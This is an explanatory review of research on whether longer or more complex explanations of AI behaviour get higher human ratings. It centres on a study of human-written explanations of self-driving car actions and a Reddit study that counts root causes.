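# Explanation length, linguistic complexity and how people rate AI explanations

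## What people rate and how length and complexity are measured

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs and behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Researchers commonly judge the quality of explanations by showing them to people and asking for ratings. Longer explanations often get higher ratings, but researchers cannot tell from word counts and ratings alone whether this is because the extra words add reasons or because they only make the explanation look thorough. In experiments, whether and how strongly length predicts ratings depends on what the additional words contain, what the reader is trying to do, and how long the explanation was to begin with.

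### What counts as an AI explanation

In the simplest case, an AI explanation is a text that gives reasons for a system's output. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that sorts product reviews into genuine and fake. A large language model then explained the verdict using cues that ordinary readers rely on, such as how much first-hand detail a review contains. The researchers asked 166 people to rate these texts against a display that highlighted influential words. Raters in such a study can judge whether the reasons are clear and convincing, but they can't check whether the classifier based its verdict on them.

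Researchers also use the term for a person's account of what a system did. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, had 54 people explain a car's actions in short animated driving scenes, and 382 other people rate explanations from that collection. Designers can learn from such a study what sort of explanation people like, and human-written explanations naturally vary widely in length and style. However, the results apply to machine-written text only by analogy.

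People also rate the reasoning a chatbot gives for an answer, such as a few sentences on why it picked an option in a quiz. Readers see the explanation and the answer together, so their opinion of one can easily affect their opinion of the other. Some experiments on length collect judgments of whole answers rather than explanations alone. These are relevant to how people respond to length, but less directly relevant to how they respond to explanations.

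### The ratings

A quality rating is a person's score for how good an explanation is, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. Much of the usual wording comes from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), which defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system or process in question. The paper treats users' actual understanding separately, as something that needs its own test.

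Their questionnaire has eight statements, and researchers fill in the name of the system they are studying. *Features of Explainability* (2022) reproduces a version for an app, which includes the statements "The explanation of how the app works is satisfying," "The explanation of how the app works has sufficient detail," and "This explanation of how the app works seems complete." The other five cover understanding, how to use the app, usefulness for the person's goals, the app's accuracy, and when to trust it. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) still uses all eight statements, with five possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

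Satisfaction, completeness and sufficient detail are different ideas. An explanation could satisfy a reader while leaving things out, or be complete but tedious. In practice the three scores often rise and fall together, and Gyevnar and colleagues averaged them into a single quality score. Completeness and sufficient detail are nearly questions about quantity. A person who sees a longer text has some reason to agree that it has sufficient detail before judging what the detail is worth, so a combined score of this kind may favour longer explanations because of the questions it includes.

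Trust is less clear-cut, because the word covers several measurements. A trust rating can score trust in the system or in its explanation. *Features of Explainability* has a separate eight-item trust scale, with statements such as "I am wary of the app", which counts against trust. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) pairs the satisfaction questionnaire, rated on a five-point scale, with a different trust questionnaire, rated on a seven-point scale. Gyevnar and colleagues measured trust with a single statement, roughly that the explanation helps the rater tell when to trust the self-driving car and when not to. That statement is also the last item of the satisfaction scale, and someone could agree with it because the explanation showed them that the car is dangerous. Confidence is a separate measure, a person's estimate of the chance that a particular answer is correct,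 and researchers can check it against the truth.

Ratings of different qualities of an explanation can overlap considerably. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed scores from 206 people for 30 explanations of the "if this had been different, the outcome would have changed" type. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many scores. Feasibility, consistency, trust, fairness and completeness all had loadings between 0.63 and 0.79 on one dimension, where 1 would mean that a score reflects the dimension perfectly. A general impression of the explanation seems to have influenced all of these ratings.

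Perceived complexity had a loading of only 0.03 on that dimension, and Domnich and colleagues concluded that complexity appears independent of the rest. But people rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal, and the least satisfying explanations were more common at both ends. A method that looks for straight-line relations will tend to miss such a pattern, so complexity could still matter quite a lot despite a loading near zero.

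The standard questionnaire also has no statement that directly addresses padding, meaning words that lengthen an explanation without adding relevant information. The fourth of the nine statements in Hoffman and colleagues' draft was that the explanation "contains irrelevant details". It was the only one for which agreement counted against the explanation. They dropped it after showing the draft to 35 practitioners at a meeting of XAI researchers, many of whom found it confusing. With the eight remaining statements, readers who dislike padding can penalise it only indirectly, such as by giving lower ratings for satisfaction or usefulness.

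The original check of the scale also doesn't settle whether length itself raises scores. Eight volunteers rated good and bad explanations of things like cruise control and hurricane forecasts. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large gap but only marginally significant with so few people. The bad versions were sparse, had irrelevant details and included some false statements, and any of these faults could have lowered their scores.

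A longer explanation can contain less information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) examines advice on when to start claiming US Social Security payments. For one married couple, the informative explanation, at 19 words, was that both spouses have short lifespans and so should file early to collect more years of payments. The deliberately empty explanation took 33 words and amounted to the statement that the best filing ages are best and depend on the couple's circumstances. Across the study, participants were equally satisfied with the agent whichever kind of explanation they got, which suggests that ratings measure people's impressions rather than whether an explanation helped them.

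### The language measures

Most measures of length are simple counts. A character count covers letters and digits. A token in these studies is roughly a word or a punctuation mark. Language models split text into smaller pieces, so their token counts for the same text differ. A lemma is a word's dictionary form, so "stop", "stops" and "stopped" share one. The number of unique lemmas is a rough measure of how varied the vocabulary is. *TextDescriptives* (2023), a Python package, returns token counts, sentence lengths, readability scores and measures of syntax with a single function call.

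*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) treats a higher word count as a disadvantage, because a longer explanation takes a robot more time to communicate. Studies of ratings instead use word count as a possible predictor of quality.

Counts are silent on how hard a sentence is to follow. For that, researchers often turn to dependency distance. In a dependency analysis, every word except the main one attaches to another word, its head: a subject attaches to its verb, an article to its noun. The distance is the number of positions between the two, so neighbours are at distance 1. The idea behind the measure is that a reader has to hold a word in memory until its partner arrives. Chen (2026), in *How Much Does Corpus Choice Change Dependency-Distance Estimates?*, gives the mean dependency distance (MDD) of a sentence as

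$$\text{MDD} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |h_i - d_i|$$

where $d_i$ is the position of a word, $h_i$ the position of its head, and $m$ the number of such links.

The Flesch-Kincaid grade is a readability formula. It estimates, as a US school grade, how difficult a text is to read:

$$\text{Grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

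Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, developed the Flesch-Kincaid grade-level formula for the US Navy. They gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test and passages from Navy training manuals with every fifth word missing. A passage's grade was the reading level at which half the readers could fill in at least 35 percent of the gaps. Kincaid and colleagues then chose the weights on sentence length and word length that best predicted those grades. The older Flesch Reading Ease formula uses the same two measures with different weights (*Readability Reconsidered*, 2025), but a higher score means an easier text.

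Suppose a self-driving car comes with the explanation "The car stopped because a child crossed the road." Its dependency distance is the average number of positions between linked words. "Crossed" is four positions from "stopped", "because" is three from "crossed", and "road" is two from "crossed". The other five links join adjacent words, one position apart. The total is 14 positions over 8 links, an average of 1.75.

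An explanation can be padded, as in "The car stopped because a child crossed the road. This event caused the stop. The car therefore stopped." The last two sentences tell the reader nothing new. The same padding can also be written as one sentence, with a comma and "and" replacing each of the first two full stops.

| Measure | Original | Padded, three sentences | Padded, one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
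| Characters (letters only) | 40 | 84 | 90 |
| Words | 9 | 18 | 20 |
| Tokens (words and punctuation) | 10 | 21 | 23 |
| Unique lemmas (words only) | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| Sentences | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Words per sentence | 9 | 6 | 20 |
| Mean dependency distance | 1.75 | 1.44 | 3.00 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5.8 |

(The distances leave out punctuation. In the run-on version, each later main verb attaches to the first "stopped", and each "and" to the main verb after it.)

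Characters, words and tokens roughly double in both padded versions. They rise together because every added word adds at least one character and one token. The number of unique lemmas rises more slowly, because padding tends to repeat words already in the text, but adding text can never reduce it. So when several whole-text counts all predict ratings, that is closer to one finding than to several. Gyevnar and colleagues tried a range of measures on their driving explanations, got much the same result with each, and reported only token counts.

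Averages can move in either direction. The three-sentence version is twice as long as the original but scores as simpler on both syntax and readability because the new sentences are short. Joining the sentences raises the grade from 0.5 to 5.8 with almost no change in wording. Kincaid and colleagues anticipated this weakness, noting that a writer can improve a score just by splitting sentences in two.

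The readability formula is also very sensitive to single words in texts this short. In a nine-word explanation, changing "road" to "highway" adds one syllable and raises the score by 1.3 grades. Kincaid and colleagues thought such formulas accurate only to within about one grade, even for the Navy passages, which averaged 170 words. Perhaps unsurprisingly, readability scores failed to predict how highly people rated answers to everyday questions on Reddit.

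Dependency distance tends to grow with sentence length whatever the writer does. If the words of an $n$-word sentence were in random order, the expected distance would be $(n+1)/3$. Chen therefore divides the raw distance by this baseline, which gives $1.75/3.33 = 0.53$ for the original sentence and $3.00/7 = 0.43$ for the run-on version. The run-on sentence has longer links than the original in absolute terms, but shorter ones relative to its length. A study that reports only raw distances may therefore largely be reporting sentence length again.

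The average distance for a text of several sentences depends on how it is calculated. *Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?* (2024) takes the mean for each sentence and then the mean of those means, which gives 1.44 for the three-sentence version. *The risks of mixing dependency lengths from sequences of different length* (Ferrer-i-Cancho and Liu, 2013) discusses a formula that pools all the links in a text instead, which gives 1.53. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Liu warn that pooling mixes sentences of different lengths, so two texts can differ in average distance merely because one has longer sentences. The result also depends on whether punctuation is counted. If the full stop in the original explanation counts as a word attached to "stopped", the distance rises from 1.75 to 2.33.

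This limits comparison between studies, but it doesn't make the measure useless. Chen compared pairs of text collections in 38 languages and found that two collections in the same language differed by about 0.19 on average, roughly 9 percent. Swapping one collection for the other changed which language ranked higher in nearly 40 percent of language pairs. Comparisons within one study, using the same software and the same kind of text, are more reliable.

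### Correlation and manipulation

Researchers can measure the correlation between length and ratings in existing explanations, or they can manipulate the length and see whether ratings change. The difference matters a lot here because length seldom varies alone in ordinary writing.

Suppose, in another invented example, that people care only about causal complexity, the number of separate causes an explanation names. They rate an explanation 2 if it names one cause, 3 if it names two, and 4 if it names three. Each cause takes eight words to state. Adding padding doesn't change the rating.

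| Causes named | Words, no padding | Words, with eight words of padding | Rating of either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 24 | 3 |
| 3 | 24 | 32 | 4 |

Adding eight words of filler to an explanation does not raise its rating, as each row of the table shows. Among the unpadded explanations, however, length and rating have a correlation of 1, and ratings rise by one point for every eight words, so a researcher who saw only these explanations would naturally advise designers to write more.

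Even with some padded explanations in the sample, the correlation between words and ratings is still 0.85 across all six, because explanations with more causes are still generally longer. A length-matched comparison, which uses versions with about the same number of words, separates the effect of causes from that of length. At 16 words, an explanation with two causes is rated 3, while one with a single cause and padding is rated 2. A statistical model that includes both word count and number of causes would also work, since word count would predict nothing beyond what the number of causes already predicts. But the model can adjust only for things somebody thought to count, and real explanations also differ in accuracy, relevance and the care their writers took.

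The example leaves open whether length matters in itself. If readers were impressed by length and ignored causes, the unpadded explanations could produce exactly the same ratings. Correlation can't distinguish between these two possibilities, which is a reason to run experiments that vary length and causes separately.

It is quite hard to manipulate an explanation's length without changing anything else. If a researcher asks a language model for a "more detailed" version, the result will probably have more words and more reasons, and either could cause a higher rating. To separate the effects of padding and added information, experiments have to vary either length or information while holding the other fixed, or nearly so.

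Both kinds of study usually collect many ratings from each person and several ratings of each explanation, and some people rate more generously than others. A mixed-effects model estimates the overall relation between ratings and a measure such as word count, while allowing for differences between individual raters, explanations or scenarios. This makes researchers less likely to mistake the influence of a few generous raters, or of one scenario with long, well-liked explanations, for a general effect of length.

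## Explanations of a self-driving car's actions

In their driving study, Gyevnar and colleagues varied the instructions to writers but not the length of the explanations, so the evidence on length is correlational. The study is well suited to examining what length predicts because it covers 986 explanations of only 14 short scenes, with several language measures and at least five ratings for each explanation. People, not an AI system, wrote all the explanations, and the car was animated.

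### Writing the explanations

The researchers recruited 54 writers in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Each writer watched seven of the 14 scenes. The scenes lasted 5 to 15 seconds and showed the road from above, with one car in blue. In one scene, the blue car brakes sharply when a ball rolls out from behind a truck, and a child follows the ball. In another, it overtakes a slow car whose driver is probably looking for a parking space. The writers knew where the blue car was heading and could replay the scene while they wrote.

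For each scene, they answered four prompts. One asked only for a description of what the car did. The teleological prompt asked why the car took these actions rather than others to reach its goal, which invites an answer about purpose, such as letting pedestrians cross. The mechanistic prompt asked how the scene influenced the car, which invites an answer about a preceding cause, such as the presence of pedestrians. The counterfactual prompt was "Describe changes to the scenario so that the blue vehicle takes different actions". A typical answer is that the car could have driven on if there had been no pedestrians.

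After the researchers removed unusable answers such as "I don't know", 1,347 remained. They left the 361 plain descriptions out of the rating study because they hadn't asked for causes in that prompt. The other 986 consisted of 350 answers to the teleological prompt, 339 to the mechanistic one and 297 to the counterfactual one. There were fewer counterfactual answers because some writers couldn't think of a change that would alter the car's behaviour, for instance when it slowed down for a sharp bend.

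These labels show which kind of explanation the researchers asked for, but writers often included other kinds too. According to the raters' judgments, 719 of the 986 explanations (73 percent) mixed at least two kinds. Even among the plain descriptions, 138 contained a phrase of purpose such as "in order to".

Half of the writers saw the blue vehicle called a "self-driving car" throughout, and the other half saw it called only a "car". The wording made no detectable difference to the ratings their explanations received (p = .44), and a Bayesian comparison favoured "no difference" by about 50 to 1. People seem to explain driving in much the same way whether or not they think the car is driving itself. But the writers were explaining behaviour they could see, not how any particular software worked.

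### Rating them

A separate group of 382 people rated the explanations. They first had a short lesson on causes and kinds of explanation, with questions to check their understanding. Each person then watched one scene and judged 13 explanations of it. This produced 5,222 sets of ratings, five to seven for each explanation.

The raters scored how much each explanation addressed the blue car's goals, the actions of other road users, and the road layout or traffic laws. They also counted the causes it mentioned, then rated it on five-point scales for satisfaction, completeness, sufficient detail and trust.

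The number of raters behind the main results is slightly uncertain. In a 2024 preprint of the study, Gyevnar and colleagues reported 356 raters and 4,963 sets of ratings, but the same regression coefficients and intervals as in the published version. In the published paper, they also report excluding 26 people who failed attention checks, which would leave 356 of the 382 raters. The published regressions may therefore come from the smaller group, though the difference is too small to matter much for the conclusions.

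Satisfaction, completeness and sufficient detail correlated with one another at .82 to .84, so the researchers averaged them into one quality rating. Trust correlated with the other three at only about .62 to .65, and the researchers analysed it separately.

Averaging three scores gives a steadier measure than any one of them, but it means readers can't tell from the published results whether length matters more for sufficient detail than for satisfaction. A modest difference is possible even with correlations above .8.

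The paper gives nine rated examples for a scene in which the blue car turns right and stops for two pedestrians. The table below summarises them and lists their word counts.

| Prompt | Content of the answer | Words | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleological | To obey the law and keep pedestrians safe | 20 | 4.80 |
| Teleological | To stay on the main road | 11 | 3.33 |
| Teleological | It followed directions | 5 | 2.06 |
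| Mechanistic | Pedestrians were waiting, and the turn was tight | 43 | 4.78 |
| Mechanistic | Road markings showed that it had to turn | 22 | 3.40 |
| Mechanistic | The crossing influenced it a bit | 9 | 2.00 |
| Counterfactual | With no pedestrians it could have sped up | 26 | 4.33 |
| Counterfactual | Not waiting could have caused an accident | 22 | 3.00 |
| Counterfactual | It could have kept going and perhaps hit people | 12 | 2.13 |

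Within each kind, longer answers have higher ratings, but the highest-rated teleological answer scored as well as a mechanistic one more than twice as long. Three answers of 20 to 22 words have ratings from 3.00 to 4.80. The answer about road markings explains the turn but not the stop, which is the more interesting thing the car did. The researchers picked these examples to show high, middling and low ratings, so they illustrate the pattern but can't be used to estimate its strength.

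### What the language measures predicted

For the full set, Gyevnar and colleagues used spaCy, a language-processing library, to count characters, tokens, unique lemmas and sentences, for the whole explanation and per sentence. They also computed the mean dependency distance. Every measure was positively related to the quality rating (p < .001 for each).

A p value that small makes it unlikely that the relation is pure chance, but it doesn't measure the relation's size. With about 5,000 sets of ratings, even a weak relation can be statistically significant. The researchers don't report a slope for length, meaning how many points ratings rise with, say, ten extra words. Their chart does show quality rising clearly with word count. Its horizontal axis is logarithmic (marked at 3, 9, 30 and 90 words), so a straight line on it means that going from 3 words to 9 raises quality about as much as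 going from 30 to 90. If that shape is right, most of the benefit comes from avoiding extremely short explanations.

The p values may also be somewhat too small. The models behind them allowed for differences between scenes, prompts and participants but, as the researchers describe them, not between individual explanations. Because length is a property of the explanation, five ratings of the same text are not five independent pieces of evidence about length. If a 60-word answer is excellent for reasons unrelated to its length, all five raters will probably rate it highly. The effective sample for this question is closer to 986 explanations than to 5,222 ratings. That is still large, and the relation would probably hold in a stricter test.

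The researchers tried each measure, found that their results did not change significantly, and reported only token counts. Reporting one measure was reasonable for their own purposes, since they mainly wanted to know whether the three prompts led to different ratings and needed to check that differences in language weren't responsible.

It is less clear that a token count can replace a measure of syntax in general. Each measure predicted quality when it was the only one in the model, but this would be expected whether syntax mattered in its own right or was merely a by-product of length. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a model with both token count and dependency distance, which the researchers do not report. They also do not report which measure predicted ratings best.

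The measures should also agree in this collection because the explanations are short. Even the counterfactual answers, the longest kind, average about 25 words, so many texts can have only one or two sentences. In a one-sentence text, explanation length is sentence length, and raw dependency distance tends to grow with sentence length. A 300-word chatbot answer, however, could have 30 short, simple sentences or 10 long, complex ones, with the same token count but different dependency distances. The finding therefore supports using token counts for short, spontaneous explanations like these, but gives little reason to use them for long ones.

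Much of the apparent benefit of complex syntax could come from very short answers, so the positive relation doesn't mean that readers like difficult language. A three-word answer has a very low dependency distance because it has hardly any room for long links, and it has a low rating because it explains almost nothing.

### Counterfactual answers were longer and worse

The counterfactual answers were the longest, averaging 24.61 words, and had the greatest distance between linked words. Sentences like "if this had happened, then that would have happened" need two clauses even when the thought is simple. These answers did not get the highest ratings, which suggests that length alone is not enough to raise ratings.

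The researchers compared lengths with a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all the texts by length and produces a statistic called U. U can't be larger than the product of the two group sizes, which is 204,633 for 297 counterfactual answers and 689 others, but the reported value is 3,833,441. The researchers must have counted each explanation once for every rating it received, about five times on average. This exaggerates the statistical certainty but not the difference in length. A randomly chosen counterfactual answer was longer than a randomly chosen answer of another kind about 70% of the time.

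Despite this, counterfactual answers had the lowest ratings. Mechanistic answers were rated higher in quality than counterfactual ones, with a coefficient of .10 (95 percent interval .05 to .14), as were teleological answers, with a coefficient of .09 (.05 to .13). The researchers don't state the unit. If it is points on the five-point scale, the gap is reliable but small, at about a tenth of a point. It remained when they adjusted for each language measure, and the lower end of every interval was above .04.

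The differences in trust were even smaller, at .04 for both mechanistic answers (.01 to .08) and teleological answers (−.01 to .09). The interval for teleological answers includes zero.

Length and kind of prompt also interacted. Quality rose less with word count for counterfactual answers than for mechanistic and teleological ones (p < .001). This test is sounder than those for length alone because, unlike them, its model allowed for differences between individual explanations. The interaction means that the gap between kinds of prompt depends on length, so Gyevnar and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that people find counterfactual explanations less satisfying regardless of length. They also note that very short explanations get poor ratings whatever the prompt.

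One likely reason is the wording of the prompt. Writers were told to change the scene so that the car would do something else, and that the new actions needn't be the best ones. Raters then judged the result as an "explanation of why the self-driving car behaved as it did". A writer could follow the prompt and still fail to explain the car's actual behaviour, for example by suggesting that it could have kept going and perhaps hit someone. More detail about an imaginary scene doesn't necessarily help a reader understand what happened in the real one. The words in a mechanistic or teleological answer are more likely to be about the real event.

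This weakens the case that people dislike counterfactual explanations as such. "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians" is also counterfactual, and it clearly gives the reason for stopping. The prompt steered writers away from that form by asking for a change to the scene rather than to the car's action. The result is still informative about length, because the same number of additional words can help more or less depending on what they are about.

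The relation also varied between scenes. A model that let the slope for word count differ by scene fitted slightly better than an otherwise identical model with a single slope (p = .003). The researchers don't analyse why, but some scenes may have more to explain. A car that slows for a bend has one obvious reason, so a longer explanation adds little, whereas a car that waits behind a truck because of traffic it can't see takes longer to explain.

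### References to goals

Among the content features that the raters scored, reference to the car's goals, desires or intentions was the best predictor of both quality and trust. Gyevnar and colleagues show the coefficients for these features in a chart but don't give the numbers. They also removed one feature at a time from their statistical model and compared the results using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit on which lower is better. Removing references to goals worsened the fit for quality the most, giving an AIC of 14,262, compared with 14,139 without references to road layout and traffic laws and 14,108 without references to other road users.

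The lead looks smaller in the simple correlations with satisfaction, which were about .31 for references to goals and .32 for references to layout and laws. The regression separates the two because it adjusts each feature for the others and for differences between raters. Even the best of these features alone explains only roughly a tenth of the variation in ratings.

The number of causes that raters counted also predicted quality, as it does for everyday explanations, with simple correlations between .23 and .26. It is the feature most obviously tied to length.

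Explanations that referred to goals may have scored well because the writers knew where the blue car was going and the raters did not. When a car cuts between two others on a motorway, the video may not make clear that it needed to reach the exit, so an explanation that mentions this gives the rater new information. A different audience might value the same explanation less.

The same person scored an explanation's content and its quality within a minute or so, so a rater who liked an explanation may have been generous on every scale, including the one for goals. Such generosity can't explain the effect of the prompts, because the researchers assigned the prompts before any rater saw the text. The prompts affected rated quality even after adjustment for perceived references to goals, and those references had an effect after adjustment for the prompts. So the preference for purpose is probably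 real, although its size is uncertain.

These models did not include explanation length. The study therefore shows that references to goals predicted ratings better than the other content features did, but not whether they predicted ratings better than word count did.

### Effort as a common cause

Gyevnar and colleagues adjusted for language because the writers might have got tired or bored and put less work into some kinds of answer than others. Each writer answered 28 prompts, and the median session took about 27 minutes, or less than a minute per answer including the videos. The researchers had no direct measure of effort, so they used linguistic complexity as a proxy. They also suggest that short explanations have low ratings because they tend to be the ones that took little effort.

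The writer's effort could plausibly explain the main result, that longer explanations get higher ratings. A careful writer replays the video, notices that a building blocks the car's view, works out why this matters, and types a longer answer. Raters then rate the answer highly because it is accurate and mentions the right things. If effort causes both the length and the quality in this way, padding a careless answer to the same length wouldn't improve its rating.

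The data are equally consistent with another explanation, that raters may assume the writer put effort into a long answer and rate it higher for that reason. If so, padding an answer would raise its rating, at least until readers noticed the padding. Both processes could also operate together.

The distinction matters more for machines than for people. A paid participant who types 60 words about a car has usually thought about it for a while, because typing is tedious and a longer answer earns no extra money. A language model can produce 60 words as easily as 20. So even if length is a good sign of effort among these 54 writers, it may not be one in a system told to write more.

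Word count is also an inconsistent measure of effort across the three prompts. A counterfactual sentence needs more words to express the same thought, so a 25-word counterfactual answer may have taken less effort than a 25-word mechanistic one. Adjusting for length would then compare counterfactual answers with other answers that took more effort, which could make the counterfactual ones look worse than they are.

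*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) offers a useful parallel, though it studied AI judges scoring AI-written answers to questions rather than people rating explanations. Within a single question, it reports rank correlations of .60 to .74 between an answer's length and its score for each of six judges. The longer answers to a question covered more of the marking criteria, and the judges were rewarding that coverage. The answers came from two families of writers, one averaging about 230 characters and the other about 520, but the families' mean scores were almost identical, at .875 and .868. Among sets of answers that were all short, scores ranged from .790 to .934. People rating without marking criteria could well behave differently, but the example shows that scores can correlate strongly with length even when judges don't reward length itself.

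### What a reanalysis could find

Gyevnar and colleagues do not report the effect of length with explanation content held constant. One of their models includes length and the kind of prompt, but they use it to report the effect of the prompt. Their model of content features includes causes, goals, other road users and road layout, but not length. They also report no relation between length and the trust rating.

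Their data could fill both gaps. They have released the explanations and ratings as HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions), along with their analysis code. A web page titled *repositories & dataset* describes an earlier release with 1,308 explanations, 947 of them rated, so users should check which version they have.

A suitable model for the quality rating that rater $r$ gives explanation $e$ would be

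$$Q_{re} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log L_e + \beta_2 C_e + \beta_3 G_e + \beta_4 O_e + \beta_5 R_e + p_e + u_r + v_e + w_e + s_e + \varepsilon_{re}$$

Here $L_e$ is the number of words, $C_e$ is the number of causes, and $G_e$, $O_e$ and $R_e$ are the scores for references to goals, other road users and the road. The term $p_e$ is the effect of the prompt. The next four terms account for generous or strict raters ($u_r$), unusually good or bad explanations ($v_e$), better or worse writers ($w_e$), and differences between scenes ($s_e$). The last term is random error.

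The coefficient of interest is $\beta_1$. Multiplying it by $\log 2$ gives the expected difference in rating when length doubles and measured content stays the same. If $\beta_1$ is clearly positive in a model without the content scores but falls close to zero when they are added, length was mostly a proxy for content. If it hardly changes, either readers respond to length itself or the longer explanations are better in some way that the scores don't measure, such as accuracy.

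The content scores should come from different raters than the quality rating, for instance by averaging the other four or five people's scores for the same explanation. Otherwise a rater's general liking for the explanation would affect both scores. Even then, people may think a long explanation names more causes than it does, so it would be better still to have trained coders count them.

The model's term for writers is important because some writers may put in more effort than others. If the files link each text to its writer, the term allows a comparison between each person's longer and shorter answers, which removes stable differences in care and skill. It can't remove changes in effort from one answer to the next, and someone may well have worked harder on the scene with the child than on the one with the bend.

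Adjusting for length can remove part of the effect being studied. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) tested explanations for product recommendations, some of which mentioned a benefit or what other people choose. It did not adjust its main results for length, because mentioning a benefit itself makes an explanation longer. The same applies to the driving study, where the counterfactual prompt made people write longer answers, so a comparison at equal length ignores one of the prompt's effects. The unadjusted difference is more useful for choosing between prompts, while $\beta_1$ with content held constant is more useful for finding out whether padding improves ratings.

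Fitting the same model with trust as the outcome instead of quality would show whether longer explanations also make people feel better able to judge when to trust the car. Fitting it separately for satisfaction and sufficient detail would show how much of the relation between length and quality comes from asking people about the amount of detail. Adding dependency distance alongside word count would test whether syntax helps predict the ratings once length is accounted for.

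None of this would fully replace an experiment, because HEADD has no pairs of texts in which one is a padded version of the other.

### Later work on driving explanations

Later driving research has used the finding about purpose more than the one about length. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) cites the finding about purpose as a reason to build explanations around a vehicle's inferred intentions. In *X-Blocks*, Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed human-written explanations from Berkeley DeepDrive-X, a large set of annotated driving videos, and found that people reuse a small number of sentence patterns, which vary with the situation. This suggests that some differences in syntax between explanations come from the scene rather than from the writer's effort or skill.

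Spectators wrote the explanations in HEADD, and they may have guessed wrongly about why a car did something. *NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected explanations from 35 experienced drivers and instructors about their own driving, covering 2,050 events on Australian public roads. Ratings of these explanations would help test the role of effort, since a driver who already knows the reason can give it briefly without being careless.

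The closest successor is *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, in which Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built AXIS. In this system, a language model uses a driving simulator to test what would have happened under different conditions, then writes an explanation. They tested AXIS on ten scenarios based on its predecessor and other earlier work. They reused the statements about satisfaction, completeness, sufficient detail and trust, but had another language model, Claude 3.5, give the scores.

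The researchers asked one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, for concise explanations because these had scored better for correctness in a preliminary test. With AXIS, the model's correctness score rose from 3.14 to 3.59 out of 5, while its combined score on the four statements fell from 2.81 to 2.36. The researchers read the judge's reasoning and found that it often marked explanations down, especially the concise ones, for leaving out exact times and distances, which people may find superfluous.

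Conciseness can't be the whole reason, because GPT-4.1's score also fell, from 2.86 to 2.50, even though the researchers had asked that model for more complex language. AXIS changed the information behind the explanations as well as their style. Still, an AI judge that rates detail more highly than people do could favor longer explanations when human readers wouldn't, and the study has no human ratings to check this against.

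## Answers to everyday questions on Reddit

Gyevnar and colleagues did not include length and the number of causes in the same statistical model. In 2017, Jeffrey Zemla and three other psychologists included both in one model for a small set of answers to everyday questions, then ran an experiment in which they added causes. People, not AI systems, wrote all the answers.

### Twenty-four answers

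The answers came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit community where people ask for explanations in plain language. The researchers chose eight popular questions about history, public health, law and social policy, with three answers to each. They looked for answers that offered different mechanisms or evidence and clearly varied in complexity and appeals to experts. Choosing varied answers makes it easier to detect a relation between these features and people's ratings, but can also make the relation look stronger than it would among ordinary Reddit answers.

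Each of the 235 raters read one of the 24 answers, so each answer had about ten raters. They rated on a seven-point scale whether it was a good explanation, then rated 20 other things, such as how complex it was, whether it had gaps and how well articulated it was. Because each rater saw only one answer, a long answer couldn't benefit from looking thorough beside a short one. The researchers averaged the ratings for each answer and looked for correlations between these averages across the 24 answers, allowing for differences between questions.

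Longer answers had higher quality ratings, with a correlation of .60. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, Flesch Reading Ease, average word length, word frequency and the proportion of nouns had correlations with quality weaker than .31, none statistically significant. The language measures in the driving study agreed more closely, but most were counts.

Twenty-four answers are too few to show that word count predicts quality better than a readability score does. Even if every answer counts as an independent data point, the 95 percent interval runs from about .26 to .81 for length's correlation of .60 and from about −.11 to .63 for readability's correlation of .31. Readability might predict nothing, or it might predict quality about as well as length does.

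Quality correlated much more strongly with how well articulated the raters judged an answer to be (.79). Oddly, they tended to judge an answer better articulated if it was longer (.64), had a higher Flesch-Kincaid grade (.63) or used rarer words (.54). So difficult prose seems to have raised their opinion of the writing without clearly raising their opinion of the explanation. Technical vocabulary may work differently, since Cruz and Lombrozo found in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* that jargon can make an explanation more satisfying even while making it harder to understand.

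### Counting root causes

Answers that raters saw as more complex had higher quality ratings (.49), although the researchers had expected people to prefer simpler explanations. A text can seem complex because it names many causes or because it goes into detail about one, so the researchers measured the two separately, using word count for detail and a diagram of each answer to count its causes.

In such a diagram, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Suppose someone explains a late train by writing "Heavy rain flooded the track, so the train had to go slowly. It had also left late, because the driver was ill." The diagram has two chains:

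- heavy rain → flooded track → slow train → late arrival
- ill driver → late departure → late arrival

A root cause is one that the answer doesn't explain, so no arrow leads to it, but a path leads from it to the event in question. This answer has two root causes, the rain and the driver's illness. If the writer added that a storm had brought the rain, the chain would get longer but the count would stay at two, because the storm would replace the rain as a root cause. If the writer added that a broken signal had also delayed the train, the count would rise to three. The researchers left out anything without a causal role, such as the writer's credentials or flowery language.

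The number of root causes predicted quality slightly better than word count did, with a correlation of .64. The correlation hardly changed (.63) when the researchers adjusted for the number of effects and for ratings of how much the answer explained, which suggests that answers with many root causes were not rated higher simply because they explained more effects. The average length of the chains had almost no relation to quality (.08), so people apparently gave credit for additional reasons but not for additional steps between a reason and its result.

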